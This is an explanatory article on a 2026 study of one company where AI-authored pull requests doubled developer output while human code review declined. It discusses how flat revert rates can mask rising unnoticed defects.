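In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got into the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

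People were also checking less of the software, which weakens the evidence that the developers doubled their output without making it worse. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

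Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault and people notice and revert half of these, or 2% of all changes. If the share with a serious fault rises to 6% but people notice and revert only a third, the revert rate is still 2%, while the share of changes with an unnoticed fault doubles from 2% to 4%.

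The flat rate is still some evidence. Customers notice when software stops working, whether or not anyone reviewed the code, so many changes that broke things immediately would probably have led to more reverts. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

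By April 2026, AI use had multiplied bug fixes per developer by about 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests of all kinds. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI tools had introduced. The researchers had no records from the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell which.
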